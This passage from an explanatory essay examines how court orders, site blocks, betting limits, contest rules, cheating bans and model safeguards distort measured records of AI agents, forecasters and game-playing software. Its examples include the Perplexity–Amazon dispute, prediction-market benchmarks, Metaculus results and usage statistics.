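A website's owner may also ask a court to keep an agent out. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser with an agent that can shop on Amazon for its user. The companies' public dispute began in November 2025, according to *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026). In March 2026, a court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping tools from Amazon's site, according to *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (PYMNTS, 2026).

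On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the court thought Amazon unlikely to prove that the agent had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws. The court reasoned that the user, rather than Perplexity, accesses the site (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). It added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*).

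Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling, calling the agent "uniquely reckless," according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The appeal concerned only the temporary ban. Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026) reported in August that the lawsuit itself was continuing.

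The ruling lifts a court order but doesn't require Amazon to let every agent use its site. *Emergence WebVoyager* reports that Amazon's site sometimes shows CAPTCHAs or denies access to suspected bots. A test of shopping agents could therefore give the same agent different scores in different months because a court or Amazon's software had changed what the agent could reach.

### AI agents that bet and trade

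A betting agent's record depends on whether anyone accepts its bets. Scoring an AI model's forecasts against a bookmaker's odds shows whether they are good enough to make money, but an agent that did win would probably have its bets limited, as Kaunitz's team did. This might happen sooner to an agent, because software can place bets faster than a person.

The question has hardly arisen so far. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four leading models with a bookmaker over the tournament's 104 matches. The models made similar predictions and could not beat the market. They differed more in how sensibly they bet and in how well their stated probabilities matched how often events occurred. The matches took place after the models' training, so no model could have memorised the results. But with 104 bets at even odds, the standard error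 of the return would be about 10 percentage points, so a test this short could easily miss an edge of 3%.

Prediction markets match traders with each other, so an order goes through only if somebody takes the other side. A simulation that assumes every order succeeds can make a losing strategy look profitable. Suppose an agent offers 50 cents for one contract in each of 100 markets. The contract is worth 55 cents in 60 of them and 45 cents in the other 40. If every order succeeds, the agent expects to gain $1. But traders who know what the contracts are worth are more willing to sell the 45-cent ones. If the agent gets all 40 of those and only 30 of the 55-cent ones, it expects to lose 50 cents. A simulation that cancelled 30% of the orders at random would still show an expected gain of 70 cents.

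*PredictionMarketBench* (2026) avoids the simplest version of this mistake by replaying offers that real traders had posted and charging fees. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from 2025, placed 603 orders with a fill rate of 84.4% and lost 2.77%. An agent that traded at random lost less, mainly because it traded less. We can infer little about the best current models from these results. The recorded traders also can't react to the agent's orders, a limit that would matter more for a skilled agent. In a real market, as in Kyle's model, buying on good information raises the price.

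*Prediction Arena* (2026) has AI models trade on live markets with real money, so other people must accept each trade and can react to it. A winning agent would be more likely to keep its account on such a market than at a sportsbook, because a venue that only matches traders doesn't pay the winnings itself. Other traders could still protect themselves by posting smaller offers or worse prices, which might reduce the agent's profits even if its forecasts stayed as good.

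### Forecasting contests that keep strong entrants

A forecasting contest has less reason to exclude winners, because the organiser doesn't lose money when an entrant is right. The forecasting website Metaculus lets people and AI systems compete in its seasonal Metaculus Cup. In the spring 2026 cup, humans came first and second, and an AI from the company Preseen came third (Alexander, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, 2026). De Neufville, who works with Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that by 20 August a bot was leading the summer cup and AI agents held five of the top ten places. In September, an AI won the cup for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026).

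A cup has only about 50 questions and many entrants, so the winner is likely to be lucky as well as skilled. Metaculus's separate comparison of AI bots with professional forecasters is better evidence of how the two groups differ because it combines ten forecasters on each side. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's scores against the professionals since 2024.

For a yes-or-no question, the score is:

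score = 100 × ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome ÷ professionals' probability for it)

The last column shows what each average score would mean for an event that happened after the professionals had given it a 60% chance.

| Season | Bot team's score | Bots' equivalent forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
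| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The summer difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the true score could plausibly be anywhere from about −6.5 to +6. Either side might be slightly better, but a gap as large as the one in 2025 is very unlikely. In the individual rankings, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

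The choice of bots matters much more than the remaining gap. The team of ten that nearly matched the professionals came from the top of the bot leaderboard, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. In the spring round, Metaculus chose the ten using questions that the professionals didn't answer, so lucky guesses on the comparison questions couldn't get a bot selected. The result is a fair measure of good forecasting bots, but not of typical ones.

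Even a public contest that excludes nobody can miss some of the best forecasters, because a company whose agent makes money by trading may prefer to keep the agent out.

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the typical superforecaster, a person with an exceptional forecasting record, 68.9 points out of 100. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports that the best specialised AI systems score 68.8. However, the humans answered their questions in 2024, and the AI systems are now answering different ones. The institute adjusts for difficulty, and its July report, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, concluded that the two were probably level. Harford notes the institute's warning that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. New human forecasts on the questions the AI systems are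 answering would solve the problem.

### Chess and poker sites that ban computer help

Online chess sites such as Chess.com and Lichess ban people who secretly use an engine, a program that finds strong moves. Banning them removes some of the best play on the site but makes ratings a more accurate measure of how well people play on their own.

Suppose someone uses an engine in 20% of games and wins all of them. The site matches this player with honest opponents of the same rating, and the rating stops rising when the player scores 50% overall. If s is the player's score in the unaided games, then:

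0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × s = 0.5, so s = 0.375

Under the usual rating formula, a player who scores 37.5% is 89 points weaker than the opposition. Someone with an unaided strength of 1,500 would therefore settle at a rating of about 1,589. The opponents' ratings would fall, because each loss to the engine would count as a loss to a person.

Whether the ban on engines distorts the record depends on what someone wants to learn from it. Engine-assisted games would mislead a coach who wants to know how well a pupil plays, but a researcher studying how well people play with a computer's help needs them. The absence of engines from a ranking of people is not evidence of how strong engines are.

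A ban can still distort human ratings if the site bans honest players. Very strong players are more likely than beginners to be falsely accused because their moves are more like an engine's. Suppose a site has 9,900 honest players and wrongly bans 20 of them, all from the strongest 100. The average rating of honest players would barely change, but a fifth of the top 100 would be missing. Banning players on evidence that they used an engine protects the ranking, whereas banning them simply for winning would bias it in the same way as a sportsbook's limits.

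In online poker, bots also take other players' money. Suppose a hidden bot wins $10 an hour at a table with five people, taking $2 from each. Someone who would have won $1 an hour against human opponents now loses $1 an hour, and looks like a losing player. Removing the bot corrects that person's record. The poker site also has a commercial motive to remove bots. It usually earns a fee from each pot, so it doesn't pay for the bot's winnings itself, but people who lose money faster may stop playing.

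### What usage statistics leave out

AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish statistics on what people use their models for. A task may be rare in these statistics because the model can't do it, because something blocks it, or because few people have tried. The number of completed tasks combines all three:

completed tasks = people with the task × share who try × share of attempts allowed × share completed when allowed

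Suppose 10,000 people have each of three tasks:

| Reason the task is rare | Attempts | Allowed | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Safeguards block most requests | 1,000 | 25 | 20 |
| Few people try | 25 | 25 | 20 |

Someone who saw only the completed tasks would find the same number in each row, but the model completes only 2% of the allowed attempts at the first task and 80% at the other two. Someone who also had counts of attempts and blocks could tell the three tasks apart. Even then, 80% might be too high for the other two tasks in general. The 25 requests that safeguards allow may be unusually simple, and the first 25 people to try a task may choose cases where they expect the model to succeed.

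A developer's count of blocked requests can also become misleading over time, because users stop asking once they learn that a model refuses a task. If attempts fell from 1,000 to 25 and the safeguards still blocked nearly all of them, the developer would record about 24 blocks instead of 975, although just as many people wanted help. Records from before the safeguards began, or a survey of what people had given up trying, could reveal the missing demand.

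A developer may not know when other companies' sites block its agent. Anthropic's estimate of how often an older model answers in place of Fable 5 covers interventions by its own safeguards and leaves out refusals by shops. A shop knows that it refused a visitor, but it doesn't know whether the agent could have completed the purchase. To measure the full effect, a researcher would need both companies' records, or a log in which the agent notes why each task ended.

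If nobody has tried a task, usage data can't show whether the model could do it. To find out, a researcher would have to give the model a random sample of such tasks with no safeguards or site blocks. If the model failed all 100 tasks in a sample, its true success rate with that set-up would probably be below about 3%. It might still do better with a different set-up, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC Prize's test.
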